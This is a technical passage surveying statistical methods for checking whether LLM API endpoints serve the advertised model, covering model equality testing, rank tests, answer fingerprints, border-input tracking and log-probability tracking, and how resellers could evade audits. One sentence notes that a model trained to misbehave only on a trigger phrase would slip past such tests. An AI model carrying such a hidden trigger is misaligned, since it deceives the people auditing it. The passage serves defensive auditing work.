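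## Testing whether two endpoints give the same distribution of answers

A tester can also keep the inputs fixed and compare two endpoints. The tester trusts one, the reference, to serve the named model. The other may belong to a reseller that could save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised version, which stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 or 32. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose endpoints appear in 187 research papers. They checked 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and the answers from 11 of them matched a different model better than the advertised one.

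### Equality on a set of inputs

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, state the null hypothesis for a fixed set Q of inputs, each with its requested settings:

P_test(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) for every x in Q

Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to input x. The null hypothesis is false if the two distributions differ on even one input in Q.

The test covers only inputs in Q. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google's own API with the versions from three resellers. On competition mathematics questions, none of the resellers' versions differed significantly from Google's in a statistical test. On medical exam questions, Google's endpoint answered 83.8% correctly and the resellers' about 37%. The researchers suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

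Some changes to a model show up even on inputs unrelated to the change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained Llama 3 8B further on programming examples and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the training data, their test detected the change more than half the time. But a provider could train a model to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and a test without that phrase would miss it.

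### Why benchmark scores are not enough

A benchmark scores each answer as right or wrong, so two endpoints can have the same score and give very different answers. Gao and colleagues found two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that both solved almost none of a set of programming tasks. The one from the company Perplexity wrote incorrect code, while the other, a 4-bit version, wrote nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks.

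A replacement model can also go unnoticed if it scores about the same as the original. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" gave answers that best matched Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.9%. A test that compared the distributions of answers to the same questions flagged the reseller's endpoint.

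An endpoint whose distribution of answers differs from the reference's is not always worse. In Gao and colleagues' data, some endpoints that differed from the reference were more accurate than it. The distance between two endpoints' answers explained 39% of the variation in the size of their accuracy gap.

### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues measure the difference between two endpoints with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two answers. Theirs counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. If p and p′ are independent reference answers to one input, and q and q′ are independent answers from the tested endpoint, then

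MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where E is the average over random answers. The test averages this quantity over the inputs.

Suppose the reference endpoint answers "red fox" or "red owl" equally often, and the tested endpoint answers "blue fox" or "blue owl" equally often. If similarity is the number of whole words that match, two reference answers have an average similarity of 1.5, because they always share the first word and share the second half the time. The same is true of two answers from the tested endpoint. One answer from each endpoint can share only the second word, so their average similarity is 0.5. The MMD is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, and it would be 0 if the distributions were equal. Because the formula also compares the tested endpoint's answers with one another, swapping the endpoints does not change the result, unlike in the test of Rauba and colleagues.

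The MMD can be 0 even when the distributions differ. If one endpoint answers "red fox" or "blue owl" and the other "red owl" or "blue fox", each with equal probability, the two never give the same answer. But each word is equally common in each position at both endpoints, so the MMD is 0. Other kernels can detect such differences but need more data. A kernel that counts only identical answers can detect any difference with enough data, but a small sample of long answers may contain no identical pairs.

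To get a p-value, the tester can repeatedly draw two samples from the reference and see how often their MMD is at least as large as the observed one. If reference answers are expensive, the tester can instead shuffle the existing answers between the two endpoints.

Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia fragments in five languages and collected an average of 10 answers per fragment from each endpoint. Each answer had up to 50 tokens. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of the models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later.) Power varied widely between models, as these results for four older ones show.

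| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Unchanged model (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

These tests compared tokens, but many APIs return only text, so testers usually have to compare characters. Comparing characters lowered the test's power to detect the 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 93% to 38%, but collecting five times as many answers raised it to 100%. Complete replacements were easier to detect, and even with characters, the test always detected a switch between a Llama model and one from another family.

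In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11. An audit with one set of inputs cost less than $1. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The test does not identify the cause of such a difference, which could be quantisation, a software error or another model.

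Zhang, Jiang and colleagues later ran the test on six endpoints whose models they knew. It flagged honest endpoints 4.7% of the time and missed substitutes 18.7% of the time.

### The rank-based uniformity test

The test of Zhu and colleagues, which compares one paid answer per input with many from a local copy of the reference model, works as follows:

1. The tester sends each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once and has the local model answer each prompt 100 times.
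2. The local model scores every answer. For each token, a program finds its place in the model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and takes the logarithm of that place. The score is the average over the answer. A four-token answer with places 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores ln(3)/4 = 0.27.
3. For each prompt, the program works out where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 local ones:

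r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with an equal score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 local answers score lower, 4 score the same and U is 0.5, then r is 0.64. If the endpoint serves the reference model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model tends to choose tokens that have low probability under the reference model, which pushes r towards 1.

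4. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly the n values of r are spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give ω² = 0.02. Values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, just short of significance at the 5% level.

The test can miss a difference if the substitute's answers rank high on half the prompts and low on the other half, because the combined ranks may then look evenly spread.

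Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test at 100 queries each. A dishonest provider might send only some requests to a substitute, so they measured power at every share of substituted requests from 0 to 100%. The table gives the average power across these shares for quantised versions of three older models.

| Model | 4-bit: rank test | 4-bit: MMD | 8-bit: rank test | 8-bit: MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
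| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The figure of 0.642 is an average over different shares of the 4-bit version, not the rate at which the test detects a complete switch. A test that always detected shares above 38%, and flagged smaller ones only at the false alarm rate of 5%, would also average 0.64. An average of 0.049 is no better than flagging 5% of endpoints at random, so the rank test could not detect the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. Its advantage also depends on the inputs. On programming tasks, it did worse than MMD against the 4-bit version of Gemma (0.136 compared with 0.170).

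The rank test was less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial formatting differences. One provider's version of Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test flagged the endpoint every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21% of the time.

### Distributional fingerprint auditing

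Miao and colleagues' method, distributional fingerprint auditing, uses five questions that each ask the model to choose from a short list, for example of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the frequencies of the choices form a fingerprint. The tester collects 1,000 answers per question from a trusted endpoint, stores the counts and reuses them in every audit. Each audit takes 50 new answers per question from the suspect endpoint, or 250 in total. Answers that break the format are counted as a separate category.

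A chi-squared test compares the two endpoints' answer counts for each question. The table shows invented counts for a question about colours. The expected counts are calculated as if both endpoints had the same probability of giving each answer, which the program estimates from all 1,050 answers.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, observed | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Reference, expected | 590.5 | 304.8 | 104.8 |
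| Suspect, observed | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Suspect, expected | 29.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 |

For example, 620 of the 1,050 answers are red, so the expected number among the suspect's 50 is 50 × 620/1,050 = 29.5. The statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The suspect's three cells contribute 3.07, 1.49 and 4.33 to χ², and the reference's cells add 0.44, for a total of 9.33. Three options give two degrees of freedom, because the third share follows from the other two. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is exp(−χ²/2), or 0.94%.

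The Cauchy combination test then merges the five p-values:

T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan(π(½ − pⱼ))

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

If the other four questions have p-values of 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, the colour question contributes 33.9 to the sum and the others together add only 0.2. T is then 6.8 and the combined p-value is 4.6%, so the tester reports a difference at the 5% level. One revealing question can therefore be enough, and so can five moderate results. Five p-values of 3% give a combined p-value of 3%, but none of them would pass the 1% threshold of a Bonferroni correction.

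The formula handles p-values near 1 badly. A p-value of 0.99 contributes −31.8, which would nearly cancel the evidence from the colour question. As printed, Miao and colleagues' procedure also assigns a p-value of 1 to any question on which both endpoints always give the same answer. The formula turns this into minus infinity, which overrides the results from all other questions, so an implementation has to leave such questions out.

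Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from 10 families, including current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They paired each model, as the advertised one, with each of the others as its substitute, and ran 1,000 audits for each of the 240 pairs. When the endpoint served the advertised model, the average p-value was between about 0.5 and 0.6. For most substitutions, it was between 0.0001 and 0.001. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of 0.005.

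For four of the advertised models, the researchers calculated that a 250-request audit cost from $0.003 (DeepSeek Flash) to $0.048 (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and that the 5,000 reference answers cost $0.06 to $0.96. The audits are cheap because the answers are very short and the researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. The test was correct in more than 99.5% of audits for these four models. It might need even fewer queries with inputs on which two answers are tied, which Chauvin and colleagues use for monitoring.

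### What each test needs from the reference

| | Model equality testing | Rank-based test | Fingerprint auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the reference | Sampled answers from any trusted source | Weights on the tester's machine | A trusted endpoint that returns text |
| Reference answers | 250, or more to simulate p-values | 10,000, generated locally | 5,000, stored for reuse |
| Queries to the tested endpoint | 250 (25 inputs × 10) | 100 (100 inputs × 1) | 250 (5 inputs × 50) |
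| Answer length | Up to 50 tokens | Up to 30 tokens | One choice from a list |
| Usable for closed models | Yes | No | Yes |

To check a reseller's version of a closed model such as Claude, a tester can use the first or third test with the official API as the reference. Neither test can show that the official API serves the model its maker describes. A tester can also use an endpoint's earlier answers as the reference, which shows whether the endpoint has changed but not whether it served the right model to begin with.

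### When only some requests go to a substitute

A reseller can make detection harder by mixed routing, which means sending some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. If a share ε of requests goes to a substitute with answer distribution R, the tester sees

Q_ε = (1 − ε)P_ref + εR

If an endpoint sends only a fraction ε of requests to the substitute, every expected difference in answer frequencies is multiplied by ε. MMD and chi-squared both square these differences, so the signal is multiplied by ε². In the colour example, sending 30% of requests to the substitute would reduce the expected differences to 30% of their original size and the signal to about 9%. The tester would need at least 11 times as many answers for the same power.

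The number of queries needed rises more slowly if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the advertised model almost never gives. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are like this. If every request goes to the substitute, five queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. If only 10% of requests go to the substitute, the tester needs 59 queries, about 12 times as many instead of 100 times.

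Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, build their method, IRIS, on such revealing answers. It asks models for random numbers or strings and trains a classifier to recognise answers that are unusual for the advertised model. If the share of unusual answers is f at the suspect endpoint, α at the reference and q for the substitute, the estimated share of rerouted requests is

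ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

With α = 2%, q = 52% and f = 17%, the estimated share is 15/50, or 30%. On commercial models, IRIS detected 30% rerouting with an average power of 85% and a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These averages leave out pairs of models that preliminary tests found too similar. Estimating the share requires samples from the actual substitute. Without them, q is unknown, and setting it to 1 gives only a lower bound on the share.

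Miao and colleagues instead look for the substitute model and the share of rerouted requests that best fit the counts from their five questions. With half the requests rerouted and 50 answers per question, the estimated share was typically off by about six percentage points. They simulated this using stored answers and assumed that every request was equally likely to be rerouted. A real reseller might reroute more requests at busy times, or send only difficult ones to the better model.

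### When the model is the same but the settings differ

All three tests compare answers, so they also react to anything else that changes the answers. An honest provider may add a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's text), use a different temperature or discourage repeated words. When Gao and colleagues compared a model at temperature 1 with the same model at 0.5 or 1.5, their test detected a difference in at least 97% of trials.

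Miao and colleagues tested 26 setting changes on DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3, and 13 of them on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The model stayed the same, so any alarm would be a false positive for a tester looking for substituted models. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, triggered alarms in at most 31% of audits for Claude, but some of them triggered alarms frequently for the other three models. Moderate changes, such as asking for direct answers or a particular output format, triggered alarms in 99% to 100% of audits for DeepSeek.

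Miao and colleagues reply that their test measures the endpoint's behaviour, not its weights. A customer who asks for temperature 1 and gets something else has a reason to complain even if the model is genuine. This is a fair defence if the tester reports only that the endpoints differ, but it does not justify an accusation of fraud. Zhang, Zhang and Qin flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and attribute these results to quantisation and differences in the software that does the arithmetic.

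A tester can also widen the null hypothesis to cover every acceptable way of serving the model. Gao and colleagues accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both. This limits false alarms, because an endpoint that matches one version will rarely differ significantly from it. It also lowers the test's power, since a substitute has to differ from both versions to be flagged.

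*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, extends this approach to between 16 and 19 sets of acceptable settings. Like the rank test, it needs the weights of the advertised model. It takes one answer per prompt and measures how surprising each one is:

z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the advertised model, at temperature T, gives to token t of the answer. Hₜ and σₜ² are the average and variance that sₜ would have if the model had chosen the token itself. The method works as follows:

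1. Find the temperature at which the z values of all the answers add up to as close to zero as possible. This absorbs most of the effect of unusual settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
2. Count the answers with z above 3. A substitute that handles only some requests tends to leave a few individual answers that still look unusual.
3. Compare the count with a threshold. To set it, the tester generates answers locally under each set of acceptable settings and finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold is the highest of these counts.

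The researchers tested 26 honest endpoints for two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The highest false alarm rate at any one endpoint was 6.9%. This figure does not cover the most unusual settings, because the researchers separately analysed ten other endpoints that served 4-bit weights, documented an added system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The table gives the statistical power with 200 requests when 10% went to a substitute.

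| Advertised model | Substitute | Up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | Up to 400 tokens, provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.6 27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.6 27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The second row shows that the test loses power when it tolerates many settings. The substitute is the same model as in the first row but runs with its developer's default settings, and the test never detected it at this share. Even when a quarter of the requests went to it, power was 7%.

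The researchers also gave adapted versions of the rank and MMD tests the same list of acceptable settings. With 200 requests and 10% of them rerouted, both tests had zero power on the short answers. This comparison comes from the developers of the competing method. Because it rerouted only a small share of requests, it does not show that the older tests would miss a complete replacement. But it suggests that much of their sensitivity comes from differences an honest provider could also produce.

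### When the provider recognises the test

A dishonest provider can also look for test questions and send only those to the real model. The five fixed questions of fingerprint auditing are easy to spot, especially when one customer asks each of them 50 times. A provider that knew the questions could even answer them without the real model, by sampling from a table of the official endpoint's answer frequencies. Miao and colleagues list this evasion as an open problem. Model equality testing also repeats each input, which gives the provider a pattern to look for.

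Zhu and colleagues designed the rank test to avoid this. It sends each prompt once and takes the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows the method. Such a provider could use its own copy of the real model to find the prompts on which the substitute would be noticeable.

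*KBF* (2026) uses harmless questions that a tester can keep replacing with new ones. The questions lie at the edge of what the advertised model knows, where it may keep repeating a specific answer that other models do not give. The method uses a binomial test to check whether the suspect endpoint's answers differ too often from the advertised model's stored answers. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and it raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. With only 16 such comparisons, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

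Hiding the questions does not help if the provider changes models after the test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend mixing a few test questions into normal use every day or every few thousand requests.

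## Detecting a changed model with inputs on which two answers are tied

A customer who relies on one endpoint may want to check every hour whether the model behind it has changed, so each check has to be very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues run such checks with border inputs, which are inputs where two or more tokens tie as the model's most likely first output token. Their method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), reads one output token per query and needs no probabilities.

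### Why a tie exposes a small change

Suppose an update to a model's weights raises the raw score of token A by 0.05 relative to token B. The table shows the probability of A before and after the update for two inputs, one on which A leads by 1 and one on which the two tokens tie.

| Temperature | A leads by 1 | A and B tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% → 74.1% | 50% → 51.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% → 99.997% | 50% → 62.2% |
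| 0.01 | 100% → 100% (rounded) | 50% → 99.3% |

At a temperature of 0.01, the model picks each of the two tied answers about half the time before the update and almost always picks the same one afterward, so five queries are enough to detect the change. On the input with a clearly most likely answer, the model returns A every time, before and after the update.

### The phase transition

Chauvin and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which measures how far an update shifts the output probabilities compared with the random variation between samples. If an update moves the weights in direction h, then at temperature T

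SNR² = (1/T²) hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h, where Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p lists the token probabilities, and J is the matrix of derivatives of every raw score with respect to every weight. The product Jh therefore gives the rate δᵢ at which each token's raw score changes. Everything after 1/T² is the variance of these rates when the model draws a token according to p. With only two possible tokens, the formula becomes

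SNR² = p_A p_B (δ_A − δ_B)² / T²

The phase-transition theorem describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero:

- If one token has the highest raw score, the SNR falls to zero.
- If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, the SNR grows without limit, unless the update shifts all the tied scores equally. Almost no direction h does this.

When answer A clearly leads, p_B shrinks exponentially as the temperature T falls, much faster than 1/T² grows, so SNR² falls toward zero. When the two answers are tied, p_A p_B stays at 1/4, so SNR² grows as 1/T². If δ_A − δ_B is 1, a tied input has an SNR² of 25 at a temperature of 0.1 and 2,500 at 0.01. An input on which A leads by 1 has an SNR² of 0.0045 at a temperature of 0.1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ at 0.01.

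The SNR also determines how many queries a tester needs. For a small weight change of size ε and a large number of queries n, the best possible test misses the change with probability

Φ(Q − ε√n × SNR)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Q is 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5%. The number of queries needed is therefore proportional to 1/SNR². To detect the update in the table 95% of the time, the tester needs about 17,000 queries with the tied input at temperature 1, but only about 170 at 0.1. With the other input, the tester needs about 22,000 queries at temperature 1 and roughly a million at 0.1. A tie is therefore a great advantage at low temperature and almost none at temperature 1.

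### How B3IT works

1. **Search.** The tester sends many different inputs, each about one token long, three times at the lowest temperature the API accepts. Any input that produces more than one output counts as a border input.
2. **Reference.** The tester sends each chosen border input 50 times and stores the answers.
3. **Check.** Later, the tester sends five border inputs three times each and compares the 15 answers with the stored ones.

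If an input splits evenly between two tokens, the search detects the split with probability 1/2 after two queries, 3/4 after three and 7/8 after four. Querying each input more times also wastes more queries on inputs whose output never varies. If 1% of inputs are border inputs, and the tester moves on as soon as the output varies, finding one takes an average of 400 queries with a limit of two per input, 399 with three and 456 with four. Chauvin and colleagues show that a limit of four is better than three only if more than 75% of inputs are border inputs.

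### Errors with a two-way tie

The simplest rule is to report a change if a token appears in the reference answers but not in the later ones, or the reverse. This rule rarely misses a broken tie, because 50 reference answers almost certainly include both tokens and the later answers include only one.

False alarms are the difficulty. If the model has not changed and an input still splits evenly, n later answers all agree by chance with probability

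2 × (1/2)ⁿ

This is 0.25 for three answers and about 0.002 for ten, so three answers to one prompt are not enough to tell whether the model has changed. Using five such prompts and reporting a change if any of them looks different would raise the false alarm rate to 76%.

In their experiments, the researchers instead average a distance over the prompts. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σᵢ |rᵢ − qᵢ|

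where rᵢ is the share of token i in the reference answers and qᵢ is its share in the later ones. With an even reference, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. If the update has broken all five ties, the average is 0.5. An unchanged model produces that average only if the answers agree on all five prompts, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

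Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about nine false alarms a year with hourly checks. A tester can check each alarm with few extra queries by sending each prompt ten more times.

These calculations assume even splits. If an input returns one token 90% of the time, three answers agree 73% of the time even when the model hasn't changed, and a change that makes the model always return the common token gives a distance of only 0.1. The search partly filters out such inputs, because three queries return both tokens for 75% of evenly split inputs but only 27% of inputs with a 90/10 split.

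### Graded changes in the laboratory

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made changes of varying size to nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the models for 1 to 4,096 more steps, removed between about a millionth and all of the weights, or added random noise. They mixed their test queries with simulated traffic from other users, because a server's load affects rounding.

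Between 0.5% and 5.9% of 20,000 short inputs per model were border inputs. One model, OLMo 2 7B, began every answer with the same token, so the researchers used the second token of its answers instead.

B3IT reached an average ROC AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best black-box method at that cost, a temperature-zero version of model equality testing, reached 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with that method cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much.

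The average covers changes of very different sizes, so it does not give the detection rate for any particular update. For a single step of further training, B3IT's ROC AUC was 0.87. ROC AUC is also a poor measure of power at the very low false alarm rates that hourly monitoring requires.

### Eight changes in 23 days

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and chose cheap endpoints, so the results do not represent the most expensive models. With up to 2,000 inputs per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of endpoints and at least five on 69%.

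Each endpoint needs its own search for border inputs. The odds that an input was a border input on one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was one on another endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if the other endpoint served a different model. An input that reacts to tiny changes in one model is unlikely to remain tied on an entirely different one.

The monitoring test used an earlier set of 93 endpoints. The researchers found border inputs on 53 of them and checked these once a day for 23 days. At the average price of these endpoints, hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year, and the initial search cost less than half a cent.

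They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for equally long. Eight endpoints met this rule. It may miss some real changes, because an even two-way tie that collapses to one of its two tokens gives a distance of almost exactly 0.5. Updates that introduce new tokens are easier to detect.

A public record directly confirms one of the eight detected changes. Together AI lists an automatic redirect from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, and its changelog dates the switch to January 29, 2026. Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and the researchers speculate that the other two companies made a similar switch. Without confirmation for the remaining endpoints, nobody can calculate how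 many of the eight alarms were false.

### Log-probability tracking

A tester who can see log-probabilities doesn't need to look for ties. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one output token with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Small shifts in these log-probabilities can reveal an update even if the output token is always the same.

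The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them before comparing two periods:

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here m is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods. If a token is missing from one answer's list, the program gives it the lowest value on that list. Suppose the averages for three tokens go from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.52, −1.15 and −3.20. Then S is (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.20)/3 = 0.09. To test whether a difference this large could be random variation, the program shuffles the answers between the two periods many times and recalculates S each time.

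The researchers tested 58 altered versions of each of five small models, with ten answers per prompt from each version.

| Method | ROC AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, so the method's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. It also detected smaller changes, reaching a ROC AUC of at least 0.9 when about 0.1% of a model's weights were removed. To reach the same level, the algebra questions needed about 6% of the weights to be removed, and model equality testing needed about half.

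All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that changes a model only through small added matrices. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary training step.

Log-probability tracking costs $0.14 for one query an hour, so collecting ten answers takes ten hours. B3IT costs $2.20 for 15 queries an hour. The two methods cost about the same per query, but log-probability tracking is cheaper overall because each answer contains more information.

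The method is limited mainly by what providers allow. In 2025, 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded, or 23%, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also prevent one-token queries. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring an output limit of at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the study's prices, generating 16 output tokens instead of one would make each query about 12 times as expensive.

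The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 2.4 in the B3IT field test, but the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds. The tracking study used a very strict threshold, which required S to be above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

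### Rounding, hardware and temperature zero

Rounding makes exact ties between raw scores common. Without it, ties would almost never happen, because the scores are on a continuous scale. The 16-bit format bf16, which many models use, can store 20 and 20.125 but nothing in between, so two scores of about 20 that differ by less than 0.125 can round to the same number.

At temperature zero, the software normally picks the token with the highest score instead of sampling, so a tie makes the output vary only when small differences in the arithmetic change the scores. These differences arise because the order of addition affects rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, because the first sum rounds the 0.1 away. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so other people's requests can change which of two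 nearly tied tokens scores higher.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows the effect on a long answer. At temperature zero, Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

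If a provider adopted such software, a B3IT search at temperature zero would find no border inputs on a fixed hardware setup, even if many ties existed. A temperature slightly above zero would reveal them again, because the software would then sample between the tied tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on more endpoints at higher temperatures, but the search was less selective, because outputs also vary for inputs that are only nearly tied.

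Hardware can also change a model's output. The 2025 study *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested models that always picked the most likely token, while varying the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. In bf16, a small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 5 to 13 percentage points across these setups. A different early token can lead such a model into a different chain of reasoning.

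According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), an attacker might use these variations to infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load. The same sensitivity can cause false alarms for a tester looking for model changes, because the split on a border input could shift at a busy hour or when requests move to other machines. Reference answers collected at different times of day would include some of this variation.

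Temperature zero can also behave differently from a very low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues saw this on many endpoints and suspect that providers have special rules for zero. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one such rule. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero and removed it in August 2025. Adding or removing such a rule could trigger a B3IT alarm even if the weights stayed the same and users at other temperatures saw no difference.

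### Hidden reasoning and fixed temperatures

A reasoning model's first token is part of its reasoning, not its visible answer. If the API shows the reasoning, B3IT can use that token, though each query costs more because the model generates extra tokens. If the API hides the reasoning, the first visible token comes after a long stretch of text that may differ on every run, so variation in that token does not show that two tokens were tied. The researchers therefore could not test two endpoints in the field study, Amazon's versions of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which hid the reasoning.

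On many of the newest leading models, testers cannot lower the temperature, so a tie gives them almost no advantage. B3IT may still work on models such as GPT-6 Sol, which accept a temperature setting when reasoning is off. For the others, a tester can store an endpoint's answers to the short multiple-choice questions used in fingerprint auditing and ask the same questions again later.

### Whether quality fell

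Neither B3IT nor log-probability tracking can show whether a changed model is better or worse. The change confirmed in Together AI's records replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a newer 14-billion-parameter one, which may well have improved the answers. In the log-probability study, one endpoint's tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text.

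Quality can also fall without clearly changing the answers to border inputs. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Suppose the wrong servers always returned one of the two tokens on a tied input. With 16% of requests misrouted, the chance that three answers agree would rise only from 25% to 27%, so 15 queries would almost certainly not reveal the problem. If the wrong servers returned a new token instead, there would be a 93% chance of seeing it at least once in 15 independent queries.

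Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A tester who runs only a few benchmark questions after an alarm may therefore also miss a real loss of quality. The tester needs enough questions from the tasks that matter to them, and needs to score the old model on those questions before the switch, because the old model may be unavailable afterward.

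## Recognising related models by how their answers shift under perturbation

A company may suspect that a competitor is selling a modified copy of its model. The equality tests described so far cannot settle this, because with enough queries they will report a difference both for a copy that has had further training and for an independently built model.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count a model as derived from a source model if it inherits a substantial part of the source's learned weights, regardless of later changes. The tester therefore needs a score that stays high after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or quantisation, but is low for independent models. Researchers call the measurements used to compute this score a fingerprint.

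Perturbing inputs may help identify related models. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers, but editing an input may still shift those answers much as it shifted the parent model's.

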